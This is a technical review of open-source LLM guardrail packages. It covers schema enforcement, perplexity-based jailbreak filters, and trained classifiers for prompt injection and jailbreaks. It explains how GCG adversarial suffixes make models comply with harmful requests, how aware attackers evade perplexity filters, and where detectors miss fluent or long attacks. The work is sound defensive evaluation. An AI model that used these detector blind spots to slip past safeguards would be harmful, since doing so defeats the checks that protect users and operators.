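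Enforcing a schema can make very small models less accurate even on simple tasks. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on short puzzles and simple requests. A schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Guardrails AI demonstrates JSONFormer on a model of this size, although Ray used other decoding software.

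Geng and colleagues found instead that constrained decoding raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on school mathematics from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the library. Their format had a field for reasoning as well as one for the answer, which may partly explain why their result differs. In a smaller experiment by Ray, adding such a field raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, and letting the model solve the problem before any formatting raised it to 40.7%. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model reason first and format afterwards, as did Fan. Developers can do the same with a second model call, at extra cost.

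### What a valid record guarantees

A valid record has the required fields, the right types and values within the stated limits, so a program can read it, but the values may still be false. In Singh and colleagues' text tasks, GPT-5.4 produced valid records in 99.97% of cases but got every value right in only 48.6%. The best model on individual values got 83.0% of them right. The scoring was strict, since "USA" counted as wrong where the answer key had "United States", so the share of harmful errors is lower than these figures suggest. Other errors were factual, as when speakers in a meeting described a target market aged 15 to 35 and a model recorded "25 to 35". The researchers have ties to Interfaze, which makes one of the 21 models, but that model did not come first.

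Ray shows how such an error can reach a tool. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid, whether the schema was only in the prompt or the software enforced it, but the details were right in 91.5% of cases with the prompt alone and 48.0% with enforcement. In one case the user asked for 30 minutes and the model booked 180, which was valid because the schema accepted any whole number from 1 upwards.

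A valid format does not make a text harmless either. A text field can contain an insult, a phishing link or a customer's home address and still be valid.

A schema limits harm when it limits what the program can do. Ray's calendar schema allowed only the tool that creates an event, so no valid record could make the program delete the calendar, whatever an attacker put in the request. The online shop's assistant could likewise use a schema that permits only three actions: answer the question, start a return, or pass the customer to a member of staff. The action field would then have no permitted value for issuing a refund, even if a prompt injection demanded one. This protection holds even if nobody recognises the attack, which is an advantage over a jailbreak detector.

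This protection works only if the program acts solely on fields with restricted values. Even then, an attacker may steer the model towards the wrong permitted action, such as a return for somebody else's order, so the application must also check that the order belongs to the customer. Numerical limits help in a similar way. A maximum of 60 minutes would have stopped the three-hour meeting, but not an hour-long one. Leaving out free-text fields also reduces the risk of leaks, because a record of a few fixed choices has no room for an address.

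### What developers use the packages for

Several sources suggest that format checking is a major use of Guardrails AI. *Validating Outputs*, a 2024 lesson on the library from the model provider Cohere, lists compliance with a required structure first among the situations that call for validation. *Structured Data Extraction using LLMs and Guardrails AI*, a tutorial on DEV Community, uses the library to extract data from a podcast transcript and claims that businesses need data extraction far more often than text generation. That is one developer's impression, but it fits the library's early design.

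Guardrails AI's emphasis has moved towards risks. Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, lists 26 of the company's posts from August 2023 to September 2025. Four have JSON or structured data in their titles, all published between October 2023 and August 2024. The four most recent posts cover a paid version for large companies, validators for personal data and jailbreaks, a benchmark of guardrails, and combining the package with NVIDIA's. The February 2025 README in the *guardrails-ai/guardrails* repository lists two functions, with risk detection ahead of structured data. Guardrails AI's *Guardrails Hub* presents the validators as checks for risks such as hallucination, toxic language and leaks of personal data, and its examples include no plain format check. Guardrails AI's more recent *Introduction* gives both purposes, calling the package a framework that "validates and structures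 data".

These descriptions show what the company wanted to offer or sell, which may differ from what its users run. Outside descriptions also vary. Among the package lists that Ecosyste.ms collects, some describe Guardrails AI as a way to guarantee the structure and type of outputs, while others describe it as a tool for detecting personal data, toxicity and prompt injection.

Popularity figures don't resolve the disagreement. Ecosyste.ms recorded 6,112 stars and 485 forks (copies made by other developers) for Guardrails AI in December 2025, but people may star a page only to find it again. The Hub's many format validators don't resolve it either, since some may have no users.

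Download counts and searches of public code could provide better evidence. Each validator has its own package, so download counts could show whether developers install the jailbreak detector more often than the pattern matcher. They would miss everyone who uses only a Pydantic class, since checking fields and types requires no validator. They would also include automated installations, which can download the same package many times a day. A search of public code could find the Pydantic classes too, but it would leave out companies' private code. Developers who want only structured output can also choose a specialised library such as Instructor, or the provider's strict mode with no extra library. If many of them have done so, the remaining users of Guardrails AI may care more about risks than its early users did, though this is only a plausible guess.

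The argument that format checking is the main use applies only to Guardrails AI, because NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard do not focus on structured output. In March 2026 Cloudsmith, a package-hosting company, listed LLM Guard with 59,827 weekly downloads and three dependent projects. Those figures indicate that people were still installing the package, but not which scanners they switched on.

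## How do perplexity filters detect jailbreaks, and what did the packages keep of them?

Perplexity filters flag text that a language model predicts badly. Researchers proposed them in 2023 to catch computer-generated jailbreaks, most of which looked like gibberish. NeMo Guardrails has two rules that use perplexity, and NVIDIA has published their thresholds, how it chose them and how often the rules are wrong. One rule stays close to the research, while the other flags text that is long and easy to predict.

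### Measuring surprise

To score a finished text, software runs a language model over it and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually followed. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard formula for a text x of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

To calculate perplexity, the software averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, changes the sign and takes the exponential. This equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Perplexity is 1 when the model predicted every token with certainty, and it has no upper limit.

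Suppose a customer writes "Can I return it", and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, the fourth root of that is about 0.22, and 1 divided by 0.22 gives a perplexity of about 4.5. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four or five equally likely words. If "it" is replaced with a fragment of computer code that has a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity rises to 56, even though the other three words are the same.

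Real values for short sentences are much higher. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports some from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises the first sentence to 1,045. A harmless typo can have a large effect on a short text because the text has few other words to balance it and gives the model little context. When Alon and Kamfonas scored real chat messages, single words such as "ok" and "thanks" produced no valid perplexity.

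### Suffixes that look like gibberish

The perplexity filters of 2023 targeted jailbreaks written by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and changes the suffix step by step. At each step it uses the model's gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the output, to find promising replacements for single tokens. It tries a sample of them and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". The search doesn't reward readable text, so the suffix usually ends up as a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and code.

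The program got the open model Vicuna to give harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues developed on open models also worked on commercial ones, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% of the time on Claude.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters against these suffixes. One scored the whole prompt. The other split the prompt into 10-token windows and flagged it if any window scored too high, which can catch a short strange passage that the average over a long normal text might hide. They set each filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests in AdvBench, the collection released with GCG, without suffixes. The filters would therefore pass all of these requests and react only to what an attacker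 added.

Neither filter let through more than 1% of the GCG prompts across five open models of about 7 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter and tried to evade it. By the point where the attack stopped working, the windowed filter still caught 80% of the prompts, while the whole-prompt filter caught almost none.

The filters also raised false alarms on harmless prompts. Of the ordinary instructions in a collection called AlpacaEval, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, with the windowed rate ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed" and considered losing one harmless query in ten untenable. They suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead of discarding them.

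### Adding length to perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas tried to reduce the false alarms. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG, which took 50 hours on a powerful graphics card, or about two minutes per prompt. They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 and almost 175,000 harmless prompts, then scored all the prompts with GPT-2.

Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all that counted as real attacks were above 200. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially ones with foreign words, mathematics, code, spelling mistakes or odd symbols. The attacks were longer because each was a complete request followed by a suffix.

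Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, perplexity and length in tokens. They used LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, so the classifier could learn that a high perplexity is suspicious in a long prompt and ordinary in a short one. They judged it by the F2 score, which like F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) but gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

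The classifier's F2 score on the test data was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000, which was close to the best value Alon and Kamfonas could find. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. The published scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts, far fewer than Jain and colleagues had. Part of the difference may come from the harmless data, which were mostly instructions and reading passages from standard datasets. Alon and Kamfonas wanted data closer to what people really send to chatbots.

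The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, which were fluent English with perplexities like those of ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas presented their method only as a detector for machine-generated suffixes. They also noted that they ran GCG with its default settings and scored prompts only with GPT-2, and that longer runs of the attack might produce different perplexities.

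### NVIDIA's length rule and suffix rule

As of June 2026, NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two "heuristics" that use perplexities from gpt2-large, a larger version of GPT-2. A developer turns on both with one line of configuration.

The suffix rule, which NVIDIA calls "prefix and suffix perplexity", applies only to messages of more than 20 words. It measures the perplexity of the beginning and the end of a message separately and flags the message if either is above 1845.65. The length rule, or "length per perplexity", divides the length of the whole message by its perplexity and flags the message if the result is above 89.79.

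The suffix rule resembles the 2023 filters. Like the windowed filter, it scores part of the text separately, so a long normal request cannot hide a strange ending. However, it checks only the two ends, where GCG-style attacks put their strings. The 20-word minimum serves roughly the same purpose as length in Alon and Kamfonas's filter, since it exempts the short messages that caused many of their false alarms. NVIDIA uses a fixed cut-off instead of Alon and Kamfonas's trained classifier. NVIDIA's page links to the GCG code but cites neither filter paper, so the connection is an inference from the design.

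The length rule works in the opposite direction. It divides by perplexity, so lower perplexity gives a higher score, and the rule flags long, fluent text. NVIDIA explains both rules by saying that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity, but that explanation fits only the suffix rule.

Two messages show the difference. The first, from NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, is a request for a plan to steal from a charity, followed by a GCG-style suffix. It has 160 characters and 28 words. In the second, a customer of the online shop pastes 4,000 characters of the returns policy into the chat and asks what it means. The perplexities in the table are invented for illustration.

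| | Request with gibberish suffix | Pasted returns policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 160 | 4,000 |
| Perplexity of the whole message | 1,500 | 25 |
| Length divided by perplexity | 0.1 | 160 |
| Length rule (threshold 89.79) | Passes | Flags |
| Higher perplexity of the two ends | 5,000 | 60 |
| Suffix rule (threshold 1845.65) | Flags | Passes |

The table assumes that the length rule counts characters, although NVIDIA's documentation gives no unit. This is the most likely reading because, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, the function receives the message as a Python string, and Python measures the length of a string in characters. If the rule counted tokens, the policy would score about 40 and pass, because 4,000 characters of English are roughly 1,000 tokens.

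Some results don't depend on the invented numbers. The length rule would flag the 160-character attack only if its perplexity were below 1.8, which is far too low for gibberish. The suffix rule must therefore have flagged this message in NVIDIA's tutorial, where the package blocks it. The tutorial's harmless example, "What can you help me with?", is an even weaker test because neither rule could have flagged it. Its six words are too few for the suffix rule. At 26 characters, it would trigger the length rule only if its perplexity were below 0.29, and perplexity is never below 1.

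The length rule still has some justification, because people often write jailbreaks as long, fluent stories or role-plays. The human-written jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas collected were longer than the GCG prompts and had low perplexities, and their classifier missed every one in the test set. A rule that flags long, fluent text could catch such attacks, but it could just as easily flag contracts, essays and policy documents.

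### Where 89.79 and 1845.65 came from

NVIDIA explains how it set both thresholds. For the length rule, it combined jailbreaks from three public collections, AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat. It took harmless texts from the same collections and added 1,000 examples from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions. It set the threshold at the jailbreaks' mean score. With that threshold, the rule caught 31.19% of the jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of the harmless texts.

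The mean is an odd choice for a threshold. It is calculated from the jailbreaks alone, so it ignores the harmless texts, and it doesn't reflect how much harm either kind of mistake does. A few very high scores, up to 1,380.55, also pull it well above the median of 47.32, so a threshold set there misses more than half of the jailbreaks.

The ranges below estimate the operating points for other thresholds, using the quartiles NVIDIA published for both groups and the two published error rates.

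| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12.90 | 75% | 25% to 50% |
| 18.78 | 50% to 75% | 25% |
| 47.32 | 50% | 7.44% to 25% |
| 89.79 (default) | 31.19% | 7.44% |
| 116.94 | 25% | 7.44% or less |

None of these would suit a public chatbot that blocks every flagged message, because catching three quarters of the jailbreaks would mean flagging at least a quarter of the harmless texts. The scores of long, fluent jailbreaks and long, fluent ordinary texts overlap too much for any threshold to separate them.

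The true false positive rate may be somewhat lower than 7.44%. NVIDIA reviewed the false positives by hand and found that some were mislabeled and many resembled the instructions developers write for a model. It concluded that the rule should generally be safe for simple question answering and for applications that retrieve documents. That is plausible, partly because the rule would hardly ever flag anything in those applications. A 200-character question would need a perplexity below 2.3 to be flagged, so the rule would also miss almost any attack of that length.

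For the suffix rule, NVIDIA generated 50 prompts with GCG and set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among them. It reports that the rule detects 49 of the 50. A threshold chosen this way always leaves one prompt below it, so the figure is not an independent test. Alon and Kamfonas, by contrast, tuned their thresholds on one part of their data and measured the results on another.

A fairer estimate of recall is 96%. A new prompt from the same source as the 50 is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Two of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 2/51, or about 4%. The reported 98% is therefore only slightly high for suffixes like NVIDIA's own, although 50 prompts is a small sample and recall could plausibly be as low as 91%. The estimate doesn't cover suffixes from other models or with other settings.

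The rule's false positive rate is more informative, because NVIDIA did not use the harmless texts to choose the threshold. The rule flagged 0.04% of them. If one message in a thousand contained the kind of suffix the rule was built to detect, about seven in ten alarms would be correct.

When both rules are on, the length rule causes nearly all the false alarms. Its rate is 7.44%, and the suffix rule can add at most 0.04 percentage points. Developers who want only the suffix rule can set the length rule's threshold so high that no message reaches it. The highest score in NVIDIA's data was 3,418.62, for a harmless text.

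These calculations are possible because NVIDIA published the score distributions, the source of each threshold and the error rates, including a low recall of 31%. A developer can read the page and decide against the length rule before installing anything, but anyone who copies the configuration without reading it gets both defaults. NVIDIA's *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* had the same two numbers in July 2024, and the defaults did not change in the next two years.

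Neither rule follows Jain and colleagues' advice about false alarms. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the package refuses a flagged message without a second check.

### Other languages, code and speed

NVIDIA intends both rules for English only and warns of significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code. Alon and Kamfonas found that foreign words, code and mathematics raised perplexity under GPT-2, which explains the false alarms from the suffix rule. For example, the rule could flag a programmer's question because it ends with an unusual error message.

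The warning is harder to explain for the length rule, because higher perplexity makes that rule less likely to raise a false alarm. Repetitive code may cause some false alarms, since a long file of similar lines is easy to predict. GPT-2 also splits unfamiliar scripts into small fragments, some of which may be easy to predict from the preceding ones. NVIDIA doesn't explain the warning or give error rates for either kind of text.

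The rules also take longer to run than the word "heuristic" suggests, because a language model has to process the whole message. NVIDIA timed them on ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens and reported these averages:

| Where the rules run | Ordinary processor (CPU) | Graphics processor (GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Docker container | 2,057 ms | 115 ms |
| Inside the application | 3,227 ms | 157 ms |

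NVIDIA recommends the separate server for production and the second arrangement only for testing. The average times include some long prompts, which the software processes in overlapping pieces because GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at a time. A typical short question should take less time.

NVIDIA's tutorial presents the rules as a "low-latency and low-cost alternative" to asking an LLM judge about every message. That description is fair with a GPU. On a CPU, the default in the package's code, the two-second check may be no faster than the judge, and the user still has to wait for the actual answer. Prompt Guard 2 was faster in Corll's tests than gpt2-large was in NVIDIA's, even with a GPU. The machines and texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that gpt2-large has no obvious speed advantage over a small trained detector. NeMo Guardrails now also includes a trained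 jailbreak detector.

### The method since 2023

Perplexity still separates GCG-style strings from ordinary messages. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tested this on fingerprints, which are secret queries that a model's owner can use to check whether somebody else is running a copy of it. One method creates fingerprints with a GCG-based search, and the person running the copy wants to recognise them and refuse to answer. Perplexities from Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and somewhat larger model than gpt2-large, separated 128 of these fingerprints almost perfectly from real chat queries. This supports the idea behind the suffix rule, though not NVIDIA's particular threshold, because a different model gives different perplexities.

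The attack may have become less important. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GCG and a variant on three open models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters and found lower success rates on the larger models. Three models from different makers are weak evidence of a general trend. But if the trend holds, the suffix rule mainly protects applications built on small models and does less for companies that use large commercial ones.

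Jailbreaks in fluent language escape filters that look for high perplexity, whatever the threshold. Researchers have therefore also used perplexity to compare attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a common standard based on how likely a jailbreak is to occur in ordinary text. It calculates this likelihood with an N-gram model, which uses counts of short token sequences from a trillion tokens of text. Counts are easier to inspect than a neural network because a researcher can look up which sequences made a prompt seem unusual.

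Other research tries to find the suspicious part of a prompt. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* judges each token by how well the model predicted it and by the tokens around it. An application could then show a reviewer the suspicious passage, or remove it and keep the rest. NVIDIA's rules already get the probability of every token from gpt2-large, but use it only to accept or reject the whole message.

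## How do trained classifiers for attacks and harmful content get into the packages?

Trained classifiers have reached the packages in three ways. NVIDIA published a paper on jailbreak detection and turned its best model into a product. Protect AI trained a model for LLM Guard without publishing a paper. Other checks are thin layers of code around models released by companies such as Meta and Google, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Prompt Guard 2.

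### NVIDIA's random forest

*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2024) describes the trained jailbreak detector that NeMo Guardrails supports alongside its perplexity rules. An embedding model from the data company Snowflake first turns the prompt into 768 numbers. Snowflake built this model for document search, and the researchers used it unchanged. A random forest then uses the numbers to classify the prompt as a jailbreak or not. The forest consists of 100 decision trees, each at most 20 levels deep. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the 41st number is above 0.3, and the forest combines the trees' results.

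The researchers chose this design after testing four embedding models with four kinds of detector. One kind stored known jailbreaks and harmless prompts in a database and judged a new prompt by its nearest neighbours. Its best F1 score was 0.79, against 0.83 for the Snowflake forest. Two of the embedding models were licensed for non-commercial use only, so the researchers used the other two, which had more permissive licences, in their comparison with other companies' detectors.

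The training data contained 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. Most came from a study by Shen and colleagues, who collected jailbreaks shared on sites such as Reddit and Discord. The rest came from a public dataset and from garak, NVIDIA's tool for attacking language models. Galinkin and Sablotny held back a fifth of the prompts for testing and also tested on two outside collections. The table compares their random forest with the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard.

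| Test set | Forest: recall | Forest: false positives | Prompt Guard 1: recall | Prompt Guard 1: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out fifth | 78.1% | 0.9% | 87.8% | 19.7% |
| ToxicChat | 18.7% | 0.2% | 81.3% | 2.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 95.7% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 50.7% |

The random forest classifier rarely raises a false alarm, but its recall ranges from 19% to 96% across the three test datasets. The 19% is for ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, only a few of which contain jailbreaks. The published rates imply that the test included 91 jailbreaks, of which the classifier caught 17. The researchers consider JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three datasets.

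Galinkin and Sablotny also tested the LLM-judge prompt from Rebuff, the library behind one of the Guardrails Hub's injection validators. With this prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo flagged 72% of JailbreakHub's harmless prompts. They claim to outperform every publicly available method from open-source security packages, but their comparison leaves out Protect AI's models, which had been public for months.

### A test set the size of a training set

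JailbreakHub and most of the forest's training data come from the same study by Shen and colleagues, so some of the test prompts may also be in the training data. The published numbers suggest that this overlap, known as contamination, was large.

Galinkin and Sablotny give error rates and F1 scores on JailbreakHub for six detectors. These figures are all consistent with a test set of 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 harmless prompts. The random forest, for example, would have missed 29 of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 24 of the harmless prompts. As of July 2025, the product page for NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* lists a training set with the same two counts, 666 and 5,721, under the name Wildjailbreak.

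The recall also fits this explanation. On held-out prompts, the forest missed 21.9% of the jailbreaks. If it had trained on four fifths of JailbreakHub and learned those prompts perfectly, it would miss 21.9% of the jailbreaks in the remaining fifth, or 4.4% of those in the whole set. The reported miss rate is 4.35%. The match could be a coincidence, and a second forest, built on another embedding model, does not follow the pattern. Even so, the 19% and 78% in the table are probably better guides than the 96% to how the detector handles new jailbreaks.

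NVIDIA's product page reports only the JailbreakHub result. According to NVIDIA, false alarms and misses each affect less than 1% of the evaluated examples. The 29 misses are less than 1% of all 6,387 prompts, but they are 4.35% of the jailbreaks.

It is also unclear which data the product's forest was trained on. NVIDIA lists different training sets than the paper does but reports the same three JailbreakHub figures to the fourth decimal place. A forest trained on other data would be very unlikely to match all three. Either the list of training data is wrong, or NVIDIA copied the earlier model's results.

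The product at least uses the paper's design unchanged. The random forest still takes 768 numbers from the embedding model and returns a yes-or-no verdict with a probability. NVIDIA has validated the classifier only on English prompts.

### Protect AI's own models

LLM Guard's makers published their first model for detecting prompt injections at the end of November 2023. They started from DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that reads a whole text at once, and trained it further on examples labelled as injections or normal prompts. Model cards, the short descriptions released with models, are the main public record of this work. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* reports 99.99% accuracy on the company's own evaluation data.

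Protect AI released a second version of its prompt-injection model in April 2024. *NEW to LLM Guard* describes a dataset of more than 300,000 prompts. The company also used this dataset to find weaknesses in the first model and generate new examples to correct them. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists how many public datasets fall under each licence, 22 in total, but names only seven. The company added its own injections, based on academic papers, articles, security competitions and user feedback. Research therefore contributed mainly examples of attacks. The training method was standard for text classifiers, though the team tried more than 20 configurations.

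The company tested both versions on about 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from its other figures.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on own evaluation data | 99.99% | 99.93% |
| Accuracy on new datasets | 94.8% | 95.25% |
| Precision on new datasets | 90.9% | 91.59% |
| Recall on new datasets | 99.6% | 99.74% |
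| False positive rate on new datasets | about 10% | about 9% |

The share of prompts that were attacks can be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, and for version 2 it is about half. The model must then have flagged roughly 920 of 9,900 harmless prompts. If the online shop's customers wrote similar prompts, its assistant would turn away about one honest customer in eleven, though a reader who saw only the 99.93% figure would expect fewer than one in a thousand.

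The larger change in version 2 was that Protect AI removed most jailbreaks from the training data, even though users had asked for better jailbreak detection. The company argued that jailbreaks attack the model's own safety training, unlike injections, which attack an application. It wanted a separate classifier for jailbreaks and further checks on the output. According to the model card, version 2 does not detect jailbreaks or handle languages other than English.

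LLM Guard's documentation is less clear about this. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* recommends version 2 of the classifier for direct and indirect injections, but its only link to example attacks goes to the website Jailbreak Chat. A developer who tried those examples would be testing the scanner on attacks that Protect AI had mostly removed from the training data.

Long texts are another problem because the sample code on the model card cuts off every input after 512 tokens. An instruction at the end of a long e-mail would never reach the classifier. LLM Guard lets developers change how the scanner divides a text, which Protect AI suggests trying for longer prompts. NVIDIA's detector can take longer inputs because its Snowflake model accepts up to 8,192 tokens.

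Speed depends on the hardware and how the developer runs the model. In Protect AI's timings, one check averaged 213 milliseconds on an ordinary Amazon server. Converting the model to ONNX, a format for faster execution, cut this to 104 milliseconds, and a graphics processor brought it below 8 milliseconds.

Guardrails AI has also trained its own detector. Rajpal (2024), in *New State-of-the-Art Guardrails*, announced a jailbreak validator with an F1 score of 0.815 but did not name a paper or the training data. In her comparison, the first version of Prompt Guard had an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of 0.666. A detector that flags every text in a balanced test set gets almost exactly these scores. The comparison therefore shows that Prompt Guard's threshold was far too low for this data, but it is little evidence of whether Prompt Guard could tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

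### Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Prompt Guard 2

A wrapper downloads a released model, converts the text to the format the model expects, and converts the result to the package's own format. The weights (the numbers a model has learned) stay the same, so in principle the application gets all of the original training. Both conversions can still change how the model performs.

Preparation matters most for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, because the wrapper has to build a prompt from the policy and the text and read the verdict from the model's generated output. Size alone doesn't determine how well these models recognise harmful content. On the independent *GuardBench Leaderboard*, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma averages 70.9 points across six test sets, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 averages 70.8.

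Prompt Guard 2 needs less preparation, since it reads plain text and returns a label. Its larger version has 86 million parameters and builds on a multilingual DeBERTa model. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* attributes much of the model's improvement to a change in training that came from research on recognising unfamiliar inputs.

A classifier with two labels produces a raw score for each, z₁ and z₂. In its standard form, the energy of a text x is:

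E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

A very high raw score gives a large negative energy. Meta kept the usual training objective, which rewards correct labels, and added a penalty for large negative energies on harmless prompts. The penalty discourages the model from becoming ever more certain about the harmless texts in its training data, which should help it handle new kinds of harmless text.

Meta tested this on a private benchmark built from datasets it had not used in training. One measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text.

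| | AUC, English | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

The first version ranked attacks above harmless texts 98.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.987). But a small group of harmless texts got some of the highest scores, so a threshold high enough to let nearly all harmless texts through also let through most attacks. This problem is visible in the recall at a fixed false positive rate but not in the AUC. Meta attributes the rise in that recall from 21.2% to 97.5% to the new penalty, but it also enlarged the training data and published no test that separates the two effects.

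Meta also compared detectors on AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on AI agents. It set each detector's threshold so that the agents lost 3% of their usefulness. At those settings, Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of the attacks and Protect AI's model prevented 22.2%. Meta ran the comparison itself, so outside confirmation would be useful.

The weights don't come with any of these operating points. Meta chose a threshold that gave 1% false positives on its own data, but does not say what it was. According to its documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail picks the label with the higher probability; for a model with two labels, that means a threshold of 0.5. The wrapper also returns the probability, so a developer with some labelled data could choose a better threshold.

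Released weights also come with conditions. Before downloading Prompt Guard 2, a developer must log in and accept Meta's Llama 4 licence, which requires products that contain the model to display "Built with Llama". Protect AI released its model under the more permissive Apache licence.

### Over-defence and PIGuard

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) give the example of a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. Version 2 of Protect AI's classifier gave most of its attention to the word "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

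To measure the problem, the researchers built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences. They ranked words by frequency in harmless prompts and in attacks, and kept those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three. After automatic screening, people checked that every sentence was harmless.

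Protect AI's version 2 flagged 43% of these harmless sentences, and the first version of Prompt Guard flagged 99%. Li and Liu compare such results with random guessing, which they put at 50%, but that comparison means little here because a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 came close, with one false alarm in 339, but it missed 72% of the injections in their other tests.

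Their own detector, first called InjecGuard, is another DeBERTa classifier. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *PIGuard*, the maintained version has been renamed PIGuard for licensing reasons. To find words that wrongly trigger the classifier, the researchers first trained a model on about 77,000 harmless prompts and injections, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any flag had to come from a false association. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 1,000 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and the researchers added them to the data and trained a new model from scratch.

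The next table shows what each step contributed.

| Training | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data only | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 extra attacks in unusual formats | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| With sentences for the flagged tokens as well | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The extra attacks, hidden in formats such as spreadsheets and web pages, improved recall but made over-defence worse. Adding the new sentences brought over-defence below its original level. Training from scratch was necessary, because when the researchers continued training the old model with these sentences, it passed only 68.1% of NotInject.

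Despite its name, "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", the method involves a trade-off. With 2,000 generated sentences instead of 1,000, the model let through 92.6% of NotInject but caught only 71.1% of the attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the same test sets they used for their final results, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

NotInject is also an unusually favourable test for this detector, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the corrective training sentences, following the same instructions and using one to three suspicious words in each. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise how GPT-4o-mini uses such words, and it could do less well on sentences written by people. Performance rose less, from 87.9% to 91.2%, on Lakera's set of difficult harmless prompts, which was not generated this way.

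### Injections in e-mails and tables

Mozilla.ai tested several of these detectors on indirect injections in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*. The attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in ordinary material such as e-mails and tables, and the 11,248 harmless prompts came from another collection, WildGuardMix. The table gives results for four of the ten models. Sentinel and Deepset are injection classifiers from other developers. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from Mozilla.ai's figures and sample sizes.

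| Detector | E-mail: F1 | E-mail: recall | Table: F1 | Table: recall | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.86 | 96% | 0.91 | 94% | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 0.87 | 82% | 0.03 | 2% | about 6% |
| Protect AI version 2 | 0.63 | 58% | 0.07 | 4% | about 25% |
| Deepset | 0.78 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | about 56% |
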